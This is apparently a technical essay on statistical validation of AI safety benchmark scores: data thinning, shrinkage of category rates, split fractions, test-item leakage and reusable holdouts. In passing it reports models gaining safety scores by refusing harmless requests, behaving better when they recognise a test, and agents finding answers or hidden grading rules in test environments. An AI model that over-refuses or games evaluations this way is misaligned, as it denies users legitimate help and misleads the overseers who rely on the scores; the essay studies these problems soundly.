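In a safety test, choosing the pooled rate by mistake can hide the most dangerous category. Suppose 11 of the 12 categories have a true unsafe rate of 8.5% and the twelfth has a rate of 26.6%. The 12 rates average 10%, with a variance of 0.0025, as in the example above. The pooled rate would put the twelfth category at 10%, more than 16 percentage points too low. Its measured rate would average 26.6%, with a standard error of 6.2 points, and would usually stand out.

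Average squared error lets accuracy in the other categories offset this failure. Eleven twelfths of the pooled rate's error comes from the twelfth category, but on half the data its total error is still less than the noise in the separate rates.

Shrinkage reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The estimate for the twelfth category averages about 20% with the best weight for the full data, and about 17% with the best weight for half the data. So if an evaluator reports estimates fitted to the first part, the worst category will look safer than it would in the full analysis, and much safer than it is.

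*Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) traces this to the Fay–Herriot model, which gives the same weight to all areas with the same sampling variance. An area that is truly different therefore shrinks as much as one that only looks different because of noise. Horseshoe priors have a sharp peak and heavy tails, so they shrink small differences strongly and leave large ones mostly alone. That suits a benchmark where most categories are alike and one is much worse, although a single bad result in a tiny category could still be luck.

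Changing the measure of error can make the problem worse. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* also considers a score based on the likelihood of the second part, which amounts to dividing each category's squared error by d, and notes that this gives less weight to noisy areas, where borrowing information matters most. For unsafe rates below 50%, the variance rises with the rate. The twelfth category has a d of 0.0039, against 0.0016 for each of the others, so it would count two fifths as much as each of them.

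Pooling also assumes that the categories have something in common, which is doubtful for safety. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that safety benchmarks cover different kinds of harm and do not measure one shared ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that AI systems that scored well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). An AI system can therefore raise its average by refusing more of everything, and the authors recommend reporting these opposing abilities separately.

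The evaluator can publish the raw counts next to the estimates, whichever model the comparison favours. A reader who sees 13 unsafe answers out of 50 can then question an estimate of 10%.

### Shrinkage tested on real counts

Chen and Lei used binomial thinning to test shrinkage estimators on real data. Their own estimator for each unit, such as a school or a college, is the sum of three terms:

- λ₁ × the unit's measured rate
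- (1 − λ₁) × the overall rate
- λ₂ × the amount by which a machine-learning prediction for the unit exceeds the average prediction

The weighted average of these estimates always equals the overall measured rate, so category figures produced this way would agree with the headline score.

Chen and Lei choose λ₁ and λ₂ using a formula that estimates the error from the same data and corrects for using the data twice. The formula needs at least two marks per unit, so it fails for single yes/no marks, as thinning does. It uses all the data, so it has no thinning gap. But its guarantee is weak for small benchmarks, because the bound on its bias is the largest number of marks per unit divided by the number of units, plus a remainder that vanishes as the number of units grows. For 100 items with 20 runs each, the first term alone is 0.2, about a hundred times the errors in the examples above, though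 the actual bias may be far smaller.

To check the results, they held out about 20% of each unit's marks and fitted the estimators to the rest, a split fraction of 0.8. They thinned the college and school data, where only totals were available. The job application data recorded every applicant, so they used an ordinary split for it, holding out one white and one black applicant for each job. They compared their estimator with up to five others, all designed for normally distributed data.

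| Data | Split | Held-out error, Chen and Lei | Held-out error, best rival | λ₁ on full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inventors, 423 colleges | Thinning | 0.00002867 | 0.00002894 | 0.98 |
| Gap in test pass rates between richer and poorer students, 6,398 schools | Thinning | 0.0246 | 0.0249 | 0.64 |
| Gap in callbacks between white and black applicants, 9,821 jobs | Ordinary split | 0.1204 | 0.1257 | 0 |

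Their estimator had the lowest error in all three cases, by about 1% on the thinned data and 4% on the job data. These errors include the noise in the held-out marks, which is the same for every method, so the percentage improvement in true error is larger. All the methods compared use some shrinkage and should have broadly similar gaps at this split fraction. The comparison left out the unshrunk rates, which would have the largest gap, so it doesn't show how thinning would have ranked them.

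In the job data, with λ₁ at zero, a job's own callbacks have no direct effect on its estimate, which is the overall gap plus a fraction of a prediction. Chen and Lei could not rule out that the overall gap alone would be best. With only four applicants of each race per job, keeping λ₁ at zero may well minimise the average error, but it can't identify a job where the employer discriminates far more than the prediction suggests. A similar result for hazard categories would mean that the test is too small to tell them apart. An evaluator would need more runs or more prompts in each category before treating them as equally safe.

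## How much data to put in each part

Choosing the split fraction means balancing the thinning gap against noise in the second part. A fraction close to 1 makes the gap small, because the first part is then almost as good as the full data, but it leaves the second part so noisy that an evaluator can hardly measure any model's error with it.

### Squared gap plus variance

The evaluator wants to know the error a statistical model would make when fitted to the full data, but has only an error estimate from a thinned split. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* shows that the average squared distance between the two is

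(thinning gap)² + variance of the error estimate.

The error estimate is unbiased for the model's error on the first part, so it differs from the full-data error by a fixed gap plus a random amount that averages zero. When this difference is squared and averaged, the cross term is therefore zero.

Both terms have simple formulas when the evaluator reports each category's measured rate without shrinkage. With m categories that each have variance d, the gap is d/ε − d. For the variance, note that the two rescaled parts differ only by noise, whose variance is d/ε + d/(1 − ε), or d/(ε(1 − ε)). The square of a normal variable with mean zero and variance v has variance 2v², and averaging over m categories divides that by m. The variance of the error estimate is therefore

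2d² / (m ε²(1 − ε)²).

The factor 1/(ε²(1 − ε)²) is smallest at an even split (ε = 0.5), where it equals 16. It is about 23 at ε = 0.7 and about 123 at ε = 0.9.

The table uses d = 0.0018, the variance for a category of 50 prompts with a 10% unsafe rate. The last two columns give the square root of the sum of the squared gap and the variance.

| ε | Gap | Standard error, 12 categories | Total error, 12 categories | Total error, 281 categories |
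|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0018 | 0.0029 | 0.0034 | 0.0019 |
| 0.6 | 0.0012 | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0014 |
| 0.7 | 0.0008 | 0.0035 | 0.0036 | 0.0011 |
| 0.8 | 0.0005 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0011 |
| 0.9 | 0.0002 | 0.0082 | 0.0082 | 0.0017 |

The best split fraction is about 0.59 for 12 categories and about 0.75 for 281. Extra categories average out the noise but don't change the gap, so the best first part is larger for a larger benchmark. With 12 categories, the total error at every split fraction exceeds 0.0018, the quantity the evaluator is trying to measure. An evaluator can therefore learn little about the accuracy of the measured rates from a single split of such a small benchmark.

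### Why shrinkage moves the variance minimum below one half

For the Fay–Herriot model with known coefficients, the variance of the error estimate is

(2/m²) Σ [d/(1 − ε) + σ²d/(εσ² + d)]².

The first term in the brackets is the noise in the rescaled second part. The second is the model's squared error on the first part, where σ² is again the variance the prediction leaves unexplained. Without shrinkage, the second term would be d/ε, and the two terms would be mirror images, equal at ε = 1/2.

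A shrunken estimate does not get much worse as the first part gets smaller. Its error can't exceed σ², because the model can always fall back on the prediction. Moving data from the second part to the first therefore brings little improvement in the estimate, while the noise in the second part grows as fast as before. A category's contribution to the variance is smallest at

ε = 1/2 − d/(2σ²),

or at zero if this is negative.

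With d = 0.0018 and σ² = 0.0036, the variance is lowest at ε = 0.25. It is 1.3 times that minimum at an even split, 2.4 times at ε = 0.7 and 16 times at ε = 0.9. With σ² = 0.0009, the variance is lowest at ε = 0, because the model's prediction is so accurate that the category's own data would add little. This assumes the prediction is known perfectly, but real models have to estimate their coefficients from the first part, so they always need some data there. In the census simulations described next, the variance was lowest at ε between 0.3 and 0.4 and rose steeply from 0.8.

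### The California census experiment

The paper tests the trade-off on samples from the census records of the 281 California areas, whose true employment rates were known. The task was to choose the number of spatial terms in a Fay–Herriot model from 20 options (3, 6, 9, ..., 60).

The best number of terms was the one with the smallest average error over the 50 samples drawn for each design. It was 15 in almost every design, and 12 when the samples averaged 30 people per area. The authors scored each method by the root mean squared distance between the number it selected and the best number.

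They first used designs with equal expected sample sizes to study the settings of the method:

- At split fractions below 0.5, thinning chose 7 to 12 terms too few on average. This is the preference for simpler models that the thinning gap predicts.
- The bias shrank as ε rose, and crossed zero between 0.6 and 0.8 in the designs with larger samples.
- With a single split, the choices became much more erratic above about 0.5.
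- The distance from the best number was smallest at ε between 0.5 and 0.7.

For individual models, the squared gap plus variance was lowest at ε between 0.4 and 0.6, and the best ε was larger for models with more terms. The paper recommends 0.5 to 0.7 because the total changed little within that range and was similar across models, which makes the comparison fairer.

They then fixed ε at 0.6, averaged over five splits, and compared thinning with three established methods. DIC and WAIC, two information criteria for Bayesian models, measure how well a model fits the data it was fitted to and add a penalty for complexity. Empirical simulation adds fresh noise to the measured rates, refits every model 100 times and treats the measured rates as the truth. The new designs sampled 0.75%, 1.25% or 1.75% of the population, or about 47, 78 and 110 people per area on average. The table gives the distance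 from the best number of terms:

| Method | Overall | 0.75% sample | 1.25% sample | 1.75% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinning, squared error | 7.17 | 9.20 | 5.91 | 5.89 |
| Thinning, likelihood score | 7.19 | 8.89 | 5.68 | 6.61 |
| Empirical simulation | 7.60 | 10.65 | 6.77 | 3.72 |
| DIC | 8.31 | 6.98 | 6.79 | 10.60 |
| WAIC | 10.63 | 6.77 | 9.49 | 14.26 |

Thinning did best overall, but it ranked first only in the design with mid-sized samples. WAIC and DIC did best with the smallest samples, where any method that adds noise is at a disadvantage. With the largest samples, WAIC and DIC chose far too many terms, sometimes over 40 too many, because the reward for a closer fit grows with the precision of the data while the penalty for extra terms stays bounded. Empirical simulation did best with the largest samples, since treating the measured rates as true does little harm when they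 are precise.

Thinning's lead over empirical simulation is small, and a different mix of sample sizes could reverse it. The authors also chose ε = 0.6 and five splits after tests on the same population, which favours thinning somewhat, although those tests used other sampling designs. The score is measured in spatial terms, so it doesn't show how much a wrong choice would reduce accuracy. For comparison, a published rule of thumb suggests about 28 terms, which would be off by 13 every time.

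A hazard category with 50 prompts is closest in size to the smallest design, where thinning did worse than both information criteria. An evaluator who fits Bayesian models to so little data should at least also compute DIC or WAIC.

The fraction needed depends on the problem. In the simulated table with ten underlying patterns, Neufeld and colleagues found the right number of patterns at ε = 0.8. An even split gave the wrong number because it left too little signal in the first part to detect the weakest patterns. In other simulated data, smaller fractions were enough to find well-separated clusters.

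### Repeating the split

The result of a single split depends partly on the random seed. Repeated thinning splits the same data R times with different seeds and averages the R error estimates. Given the data, the splits are independent, so averaging divides the variance from splitting by R. It does not reduce the noise in the data, because every split starts from the same measured rates.

Consider the earlier choice between separate rates and one pooled rate, now with 12 categories, an even split and a known overall average. On half the data, pooling has the smaller error by 0.0011. The estimate of that difference has the following standard error:

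| Number of splits | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0031 |
| 5 | 0.0019 |
| 20 | 0.0016 |
| Unlimited | 0.0014 |

Five splits remove most of the noise that repetition can remove. Going from three splits to five also brought only a small improvement in the census experiment. Even with unlimited splits, the standard error would be larger than the difference, so the result of this comparison would often be due to chance.

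Repetition doesn't reduce the gap either. At split fractions below 0.5, more repeats made the census choices more consistent, but consistently too simple.

The spread of the five results leaves out the noise in the data, so it is not a standard error for their average. Cross-validation has a similar problem. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes that repetitions of cross-validation depend on each other, and cites a proof that no formula based on the fold results alone gives an unbiased variance estimate for every kind of data.

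### Folds or independent repeats

Multi-fold thinning divides each observation into K independent parts, or folds, that add up to the original. The evaluator fits the model to the sum of all folds but one, checks it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until each fold has been the check once. Five equal folds give a split fraction of 0.8, or 0.6 if the evaluator holds out two at a time.

Neufeld and colleagues usually identified the right number of patterns or clusters more often with five folds than with one split at the same fraction. But they compared five fits with one, so part of the benefit could come from averaging alone.

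The census study compared five folds with five independent repeats, both at ε = 0.8. Across three designs and four model sizes, the variance of the error estimate was 1.23 to 1.69 times as high with folds as with repeats. The ratio tended to be higher for models with more terms. The exact ratios are rough because each design had only 50 samples, but all twelve were above 1.

The folds do worse than independent repeats because their noise must sum to zero. If one fold has a large positive error, the errors in the others must add up to an equally large negative one. This makes the errors negatively correlated but their squares positively correlated, and the error estimate contains the squares. For five folds, this alone makes the variance of the average square 1.25 times what it would be with independent repeats.

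However, these ratios apply to the error estimate for a single model. When an evaluator scores two models on the same splits, the squared noise in the second part is the same for both and cancels in the difference between their error estimates. For separate versus pooled rates with 12 categories and ε = 0.8, splitting adds a standard error of 0.0016 to the difference with five repeats, but only 0.0008 with five folds. Folds may therefore be better for ranking models, even if repeats are better for estimating the size of each model's error.

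### Extrapolating to the full data

An evaluator could also try to remove the gap by measuring a model's error at several split fractions and extending the trend to ε = 1. The census study tried this by plotting the error estimates against t = (1 − ε)/ε, which is zero for the full data, and the gap was almost linear in t.

The extrapolated values still led to worse choices than the best single split fraction in five of the six designs. With 125 people per area, a straight line fitted between ε = 0.3 and 0.7 missed the best number of terms by 16.1, compared with 4.3 for an even split and 6.3 for ε = 0.6.

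Extrapolating to t = 0 amplifies noise. With one estimate at ε = 0.5 and one at ε = 0.7, the line's value at t = 0 is 1.75 times the estimate at 0.7 minus 0.75 times the estimate at 0.5. For unshrunk rates and independent splits, this value has about 3.5 times the variance of the estimate at 0.7 alone. Estimates at larger fractions would shorten the extrapolation, but they are noisier, and adding one at ε = 0.8 made the census results worse.

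### Cross-validation and linked noise

Ordinary cross-validation has the same trade-off. With K folds, each fit uses (K − 1)/K of the data. *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025) suggests 10 to 20 folds for precise measurements (fractions of 0.9 to 0.95) and 2 to 5 for noisy ones, such as surveys (0.5 to 0.8). Safety scores for small categories are noisy, so this advice roughly agrees with the census result.

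For normal data, though, there is a way to use a very large first part without the usual increase in noise. Liu, Panigrahi and Soloff (2024), in *Cross-Validation with Antithetic Gaussian Randomization*, link the artificial noise across repeats so that it sums to zero. Repeat k uses noise ωₖ with the same variance as the measurement:

- The copy for fitting is y + √α ωₖ.
- The copy for checking is y − ωₖ/√α.

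This is thinning with rescaled parts and α = (1 − ε)/ε. As ε approaches 1, α approaches zero and the noise in the checking copy becomes very large. Liu and colleagues remove most of it in two steps. First, they subtract the square of the noise actually drawn, ωₖ²/α, whereas the census study subtracted only its average. The remaining error is mainly the noise multiplied by the difference between the model's estimate and the measured rate. Second, they use noise values that sum to zero across the repeats. When α is small, the difference is almost the same in every repeat, so these errors nearly cancel.

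Liu and colleagues proved that the variance stays bounded as the gap shrinks to zero, for estimates that change smoothly with the data. With independent noise, the variance grows without limit. In a simulated curve-fitting problem with 100 observations, two linked repeats at ε ≈ 0.99 estimated the prediction error more accurately than leave-one-out cross-validation, which needed 100 fits.

Chattopadhyay, Liu and Panigrahi (2026), in *On the optimality of antithetic randomization for cross-validation*, proved that among schemes where all repeats have equally correlated normal noise, the variance stays bounded only if the noise sums to zero. Even with zero-sum noise, the variance can grow in proportion to 1/√α for estimates that jump, such as those from a model that drops any predictor whose effect is below a threshold. This is still slower than the 1/α growth with independent noise.

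Liu and colleagues also used their method to tune a program that removes noise from an image. They counted how often each kind of noise led to the best of 20 settings in 100 simulations, with two repeats each:

| ε (approximate) | Linked noise | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 96 | 64 |
| 0.91 | 51 | 49 |
| 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

At ε ≈ 0.83 the gap differed so much between settings that both methods always chose a wrong one. This seems to conflict with the census advice of 0.5 to 0.7 because the image was so large. Averaging over its 158,404 pixels (398 × 398) removes nearly all the noise in the error estimate, so the gap determines the result. In a benchmark with a dozen categories, averaging removes much less of the noise, which then affects the result more than the gap does.

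The image test also shows why every candidate should get the same splits. When Liu and colleagues drew new noise for each setting, the independent method's success rate at ε ≈ 0.99 fell from 64% to below 10%.

Linked noise could suit category averages that are close to normal and have accurately known standard errors. It's less useful for counts of unsafe answers, since an item with ten runs can't be split at a fraction between 0.9 and 1.

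### Settings for a benchmark with hazard categories

Suppose an evaluator has 12 hazard categories and wants to choose between several statistical models of the unsafe rates. A reasonable starting point is ε = 0.6 with five seeds, all fixed in advance. With ten runs per item, the first part gets six runs and the second gets four. With five runs per item, they get three and two. The evaluator fits every candidate to the same five first parts, averages each one's error estimates, and refits the chosen model to the full data before publishing.

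Only some of this advice has a proof behind it:

| Advice or assumption | Support |
|---|---|
| The error to balance is the squared gap plus the variance | Proof for any estimator, given normal data and known variances |
| The gap shrinks steadily as ε rises | Proof for a correct Fay–Herriot model with known σ² |
| With shrinkage, the variance rises from ε = 0.5 upwards | Proof for the same model with known coefficients |
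| R independent splits divide the splitting noise by R | Proof for any data and any model |
| ε should be between 0.5 and 0.7 | California census experiment |
| About five splits are enough | California census experiment |
| Extrapolation does more harm than good | California census experiment |

The squared-gap formula also holds for binomial counts if the evaluator uses an unbiased correction for their noise, but the exact variance formulas don't, because they assume a normal distribution.

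The numerical settings are less certain for safety benchmarks. Having 12 categories instead of 281 areas multiplies the variance of the error estimate by about 23, all else equal, which favours a smaller first part. But having so few categories also makes a model's coefficients harder to estimate, which widens the gap and favours a larger first part. Before looking at the scores, the evaluator can simulate this trade-off by choosing plausible true rates for the 12 categories, generating test results from them, and checking which split fraction most often selects the model with the smallest full-data error.

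A developer who wants to pick the safest of twenty versions has a simpler trade-off. The average unsafe rate has no thinning gap, so the only drawback of a larger first part is a less precise reported score. If run noise is the only noise, the standard error of that score is 1.4 times its full-data value at ε = 0.5, 1.6 times at 0.6 and 3.2 times at 0.9. The developer should also use a single split, because different seeds could pick different versions, and an average of their second-part scores would not describe any one of them.

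## What thinning cannot do about leaked test items

Luck is only one reason why a safety score can look better than it should. The items may have leaked into the training data, or developers may have tuned the model many times against the same items. A split of the runs helps with some of these problems and not with others:

| Problem | How it arises | What a sealed second part reveals |
|---|---|---|
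| Leaked items | The items, or close copies, enter the training data | Nothing |
| Repeated tuning | Developers change the model after each score on the same items | Luck in the sampled answers, but not a fit to these particular items |
| Lucky pick | Someone reports the run or version that scored best | Luck in the sampled answers |

### Both parts are wrong by the same amount

Suppose a model that had never seen item i would answer it unsafely with probability pᵢ, and a leak lowers this to pᵢ − cᵢ. The developer runs each item r times and thins the counts.

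1. The number of unsafe answers to item i is binomial, with r runs and rate pᵢ − cᵢ.
2. Thinning a binomial count gives two independent binomial counts with the same rate, so both parts have rate pᵢ − cᵢ.
3. Averaged over items, the expected score is p̄ − c̄ on the first part, on the second part and on the full data.
4. The thinning gap is therefore zero, and all three scores are too low by c̄.

The two parts differ only through run noise, so comparing them gives no information about c̄. More runs make matters worse, because they narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. If a leak lowers the unsafe rate on 100 items from 10% to 4%, a second part with ten runs per item has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 2.8% to 5.2%, which excludes the original 10%. Adding items with the same kind of leak doesn't help either. *RefusalBench* (2025),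 a test of whether models know when to decline a question, includes a proof that a fixed benchmark becomes unreliable at any sample size once contamination is large enough.

Leaked items can even make the two parts agree more closely, so close agreement doesn't show that a test is clean. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, sampled 50 answers to each of 1,319 mathematics questions from a contaminated Llama 2 model. The answers to leaked questions clustered around the one the model produces when it always picks the most likely next word, while the answers to questions it had not seen spread out.

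A random item split made after training has the same weakness. If 40 of the 100 items leaked, each half will contain about 20 of them.

### When only one model has seen the items

Suppose Model E has never seen the benchmark and Model F trained on it:

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate on unseen prompts of this kind | 8% | 10% |
| Expected score, full data | 8% | 4% |
| Expected score, first part | 8% | 4% |
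| Expected score, second part | 8% | 4% |

F is 2 points more dangerous than E but looks 4 points safer, so the comparison is wrong by 6 points even though the differential gap is zero. With ten runs per item in the second part, the standard error of the difference from run noise is at most 1.1 points, so F would almost certainly look safer on both parts.

If both models had seen the leaked items and gained equally from them, their order would not change. Tan, Li and Shen (2026) note in *Uncheatable Eval* that inflated scores don't necessarily reorder a leaderboard, but that the same overlap with training data affects models differently.

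If a metric does have a thinning gap, a leak can change that gap. One example is the share of prompts with at least one unsafe answer in ten runs. If a leak lowers the unsafe rate on every prompt from 13% to 4%, the gap for an even split shrinks from −25 to −15 percentage points. A developer who didn't already know the gap without the leak couldn't tell that it had shrunk.

Other errors that affect every run behave like a leak, with the same effect in both parts. A judge that misses a fifth of unsafe answers turns a true unsafe-answer rate of 10% into a measured 8% in both parts. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on the MLCommons safety benchmark, lists an imperfect evaluator among its main sources of uncertainty. A model that behaves better because it recognises a test will also behave better in both parts. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats this as a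 separate threat because no answer has leaked.

### How far leaks change capability scores

The most direct evidence comes from tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which are models before any training to follow instructions. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. They counted a test item as leaked if the model wrote out the complete item and its reference answer when neither was in the input. They then marked every leaked item wrong and recomputed the average over 20 benchmarks:

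| Base model | Original score | Leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first to last, but it gives no credit for leaked questions that the model could have solved anyway, so it doesn't estimate how the model would score without the leak. The published figures allow a rough check of how much the leak helped. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ERNIE reproduced 80.1% of the items. Its overall score of 91.2% works out at about 92% on those items and 87% on the rest. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, it scored about 97% on the items it didn't reproduce, close to its overall 98.6%. Either the leak added little on these benchmarks, or the remaining items had leaked too, in a form that the test missed.

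Exposure can also differ between successive versions of one developer's model, which the developer wants to compare. The same researchers looked for cases where an AI agent stated grading rules that appeared only in a coding benchmark's hidden tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. An automatic judge made these counts, so they are approximate.

Another approach is to change the questions and see whether scores fall. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% on 89 coding tasks with altered requirements or starting code, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, so that they described key terms indirectly. Six older models lost 7.0 points on average. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions,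 gained 8.9 points on a simpler set of paraphrases. Rewording can make a question harder or easier, so none of these score changes measures the effect of the leak alone.

### Detection and repair

Methods of detecting leaks disagree widely. Reddy and Karmakar checked the same 513 MMLU questions in two ways. A web search flagged 13.8% of the questions, those for which the results contained much of the wording and the correct answer. A recall probe, which hid a word or a wrong answer option and asked the model to restore it, flagged 72.5% on average. The web search misses copies that the search engine doesn't return, while the recall probe probably flags too many questions, since a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

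Searching training text directly is more reliable, if the text is available. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexed 46 terabytes of web text and training data and found non-trivial overlap for 12 of 24 capability benchmarks, including up to 40% of the entries in the reading test SQuAD. The search can't show whether a given model trained on those pages.

Exact matching also misses close copies. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of the items in the coding test HumanEval but only 6.1% in HumanEval+, which reuses the same problems with more tests and its own reference solutions. The model had clearly seen the problems, but the strict rule also required the solution to match. For the same reason, deleting exact copies from the training data does not fully fix the leak. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases,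 fragments of solutions and synthetic data can remain and still point to the answer.

Other repairs leave the model unchanged but alter how it generates text, to suppress memorised answers. Researchers usually judge such a repair by comparing the repaired model's average score with that of a clean model. Hou and colleagues show why this is misleading. If the repair leaves half the questions 20 points too high and pushes the other half 20 points too low, the averages match even though the score on every question is wrong. When they compared the models question by question, earlier repairs worked much less well than their averages suggested. Their own method, which reduces the probability of the next word whenever the model starts repeating a memorised sequence, came closest to the clean model. On a safety benchmark, errors that cancel in the average could still distort the score for every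 hazard category.

### Evidence from safety benchmarks

The evidence on safety benchmarks is much weaker. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, warns that test data may leak into the fine-tuning that teaches models to behave well, but it gives no measurements. Two studies compare old safety items with new ones, but neither isolates the effect of a leak.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested 24 models on new harmful prompts generated from a database of real AI incidents. Llama 3.3 70B scored 93.8% on an existing set of safety benchmarks and 51.7% on the new prompts. The two rankings of the models were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.016 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers attribute this to the makeup of the old average rather than to a leak. It mixed seven tests of refusal with two that check answers for harmful language, and models that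 refuse more do worse on those two. With the refusal tests alone, the correlation rose to 0.670. The researchers also chose the new prompts partly for being difficult and for separating models, which widens the gap in scores. Qwen3.5 27B scored higher on the new prompts (99.1%) than on the old benchmarks (85.6%), which a leak of the old items would not explain.

In *SDEval*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) altered the text and images of existing safety items. All 17 models scored 0.5 to 10.7 points lower on safety on one altered benchmark than on the original. But the alterations included typing errors, mixed languages and known jailbreak tricks, which could cause such a drop even if no model had seen the original items.

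The numbers from capability tests may not apply to safety tests either. A leaked mathematics problem often comes with its answer, whereas a leaked list of harmful requests usually does not. The leaked list would lower the unsafe rate mainly if developers also trained the model to refuse those requests. If the training data contained the requests with harmful answers, the unsafe rate could rise, making c negative. Researchers could settle this by training copies of one model with and without the benchmark and comparing their unsafe rates on old and new prompts.

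### Sealed, new and generated items

A developer can avoid direct leaks by sealing some items before training starts and using them only for the final check. This is an item split whose timing matters as much as its randomness. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination and point out that sealing stops only one. The model may still have trained on the items' source documents, on reports of the events they ask about, or on many items built from the same template. For instance, a sealed prompt that uses a well-known jailbreak format is not entirely new to the model.

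The fifth kind of leak occurs during the test, when an AI agent finds the answers on the web or in files left in the test environment. Splitting the runs at random can't catch this, even though it happens in only some runs, because both parts have the same expected share of affected runs. The developer has to read the transcripts instead.

Sealed items are also hard for outsiders to check, as Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*. They propose publishing each item as the internal numbers a model computes while reading it, so that others can run the test but not train on its text. This is still a proposal, and it depends on translating those numbers accurately between different models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) suggests mixing stable public items with regularly refreshed secret ones.

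Newly written prompts avoid old leaks and let the developer measure them. Suppose the developer writes 100 new prompts that are as hard as the old 100. Model F should have an unsafe rate of about 4% on the old prompts and 10% on the new. With one run per prompt, the standard error of the difference is 3.6 points, so the developer would often fail to detect the 6-point difference. Detecting it four times in five would take about 280 prompts in each set. If the new prompts are harder than the old ones, a model known to be clean, such as E, will also do worse on them. The developer can correct for this by subtracting E's change from F's, which adds noise.

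New items stay useful only briefly, because they can leak once developers start using them. They also make it hard to compare this year's scores with last year's. Tan and colleagues note that a recent date doesn't prove an item is clean, since new text may repeat old material.

Generated variants are easier to replace. In *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (2025), researchers trained a small coding model on a benchmark's test items for 20 rounds, then tested it on the originals and on automatically altered versions. For one method of altering the items, the training had almost no effect on the score on the altered versions. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) generate reasoning problems from more than 10¹⁵ possibilities per task, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the exact problem. It can still learn to solve that type of problem, which they count as genuine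 ability.

This is harder to accept for safety, because a model that has learned to refuse one template of harmful request may fail when an attacker changes the template. Safety items also have no automatic solver to confirm the right answer. Deniz and colleagues checked 200 of their safety prompts by hand, and two people both agreed with the automatic label on 93.5% of them. Their rankings were stable across three independently generated sets, with an average correlation of about 0.93.

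### Tuning against a score with a sealed part

Repeated tuning needs a different remedy because it does harm through the scores. Suppose a developer tests each new version on the same 100 items, thins the results and looks only at the first part until the final version is ready. The final version's second part is then a fair measure of its unsafe rate on these 100 items, however many rounds of tuning came before.

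But the second part can't show whether the improvement carries over to other prompts. In the self-improvement loops that Hu and Tang studied, a split of the runs would have exposed only the inflation due to luck in the answers.

Thinning an average with a standard error that includes item noise gives more protection, but only against choices based on the published score. Noise in the score does not protect against a developer who trains on the items, because that developer learns about them directly.

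The noise also wears out if a leaderboard draws it afresh for every request. Suppose someone asks for the score of one version several times and averages the published first parts, each from an even split. The correlation between that average and the latest second part is:

| Published first parts | Correlation with the latest second part |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.66 |

If the leaderboard draws new noise for each request, repeated requests average out the noise and reveal more of the full score. Testing twenty nearly identical versions of a model has much the same effect. The leaderboard can prevent this by drawing the noise once and reusing it, including the part that versions share because they answer the same items.

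### Reusable holdouts and noisy leaderboards

Computer scientists have developed ways to use the same sealed data many times. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a program called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the sealed data, or holdout. Applied to a safety benchmark, it would work as follows:

1. The developer measures a version's unsafe rate on a public set of items.
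2. The program compares this with the rate on the sealed items, using a threshold with some random noise.
3. If the two rates are close, the program returns the public rate. The developer learns only that they agree.
4. If they are far apart, it returns the sealed rate with added noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

In a simulation with 10,000 random attributes and coin-flip labels, no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst who reused an ordinary holdout of 10,000 records to choose 500 attributes reported an accuracy of over 63%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting.

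Each answer can weaken the holdout because it can steer the developer's next step. After 20 yes/no answers, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible histories, and each could lead to a different next version. If at most two of the answers raised an alarm, only 211 histories are possible. Dwork and colleagues prove, for a related program, that reuse multiplies the chance of a misleading answer by at most the number of possible histories. An answer that finds agreement therefore raises this bound only a little, while one that detects overfitting raises it a lot. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) reports that, as a result, the number of bad hypotheses Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size.

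*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies the same idea to competition leaderboards. Its method shows a new score only if it beats the best so far by more than a set margin, and rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Suppose the lowest unsafe rate on the board is 12% and the margin is 3 points. A version measured at 10% leaves the board at 12%, while one measured at 8% changes it to 9%. After that, the board can change at most twice more. Starting from 12%, the board can show 3,311 different sequences of scores over 20 submissions, each scored on 100 answers. That is less than 12 bits of information, whereas exact scores would reveal up to 133 bits.

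The guarantees require far more items than most safety benchmarks have. The table gives the number that the theorems require for 20 versions, an error of at most 10 points and 95% confidence:

| Method | Items required |
|---|---|
| All versions fixed before testing | About 330 |
| Ladder with a margin of 5 points | About 33,000 |
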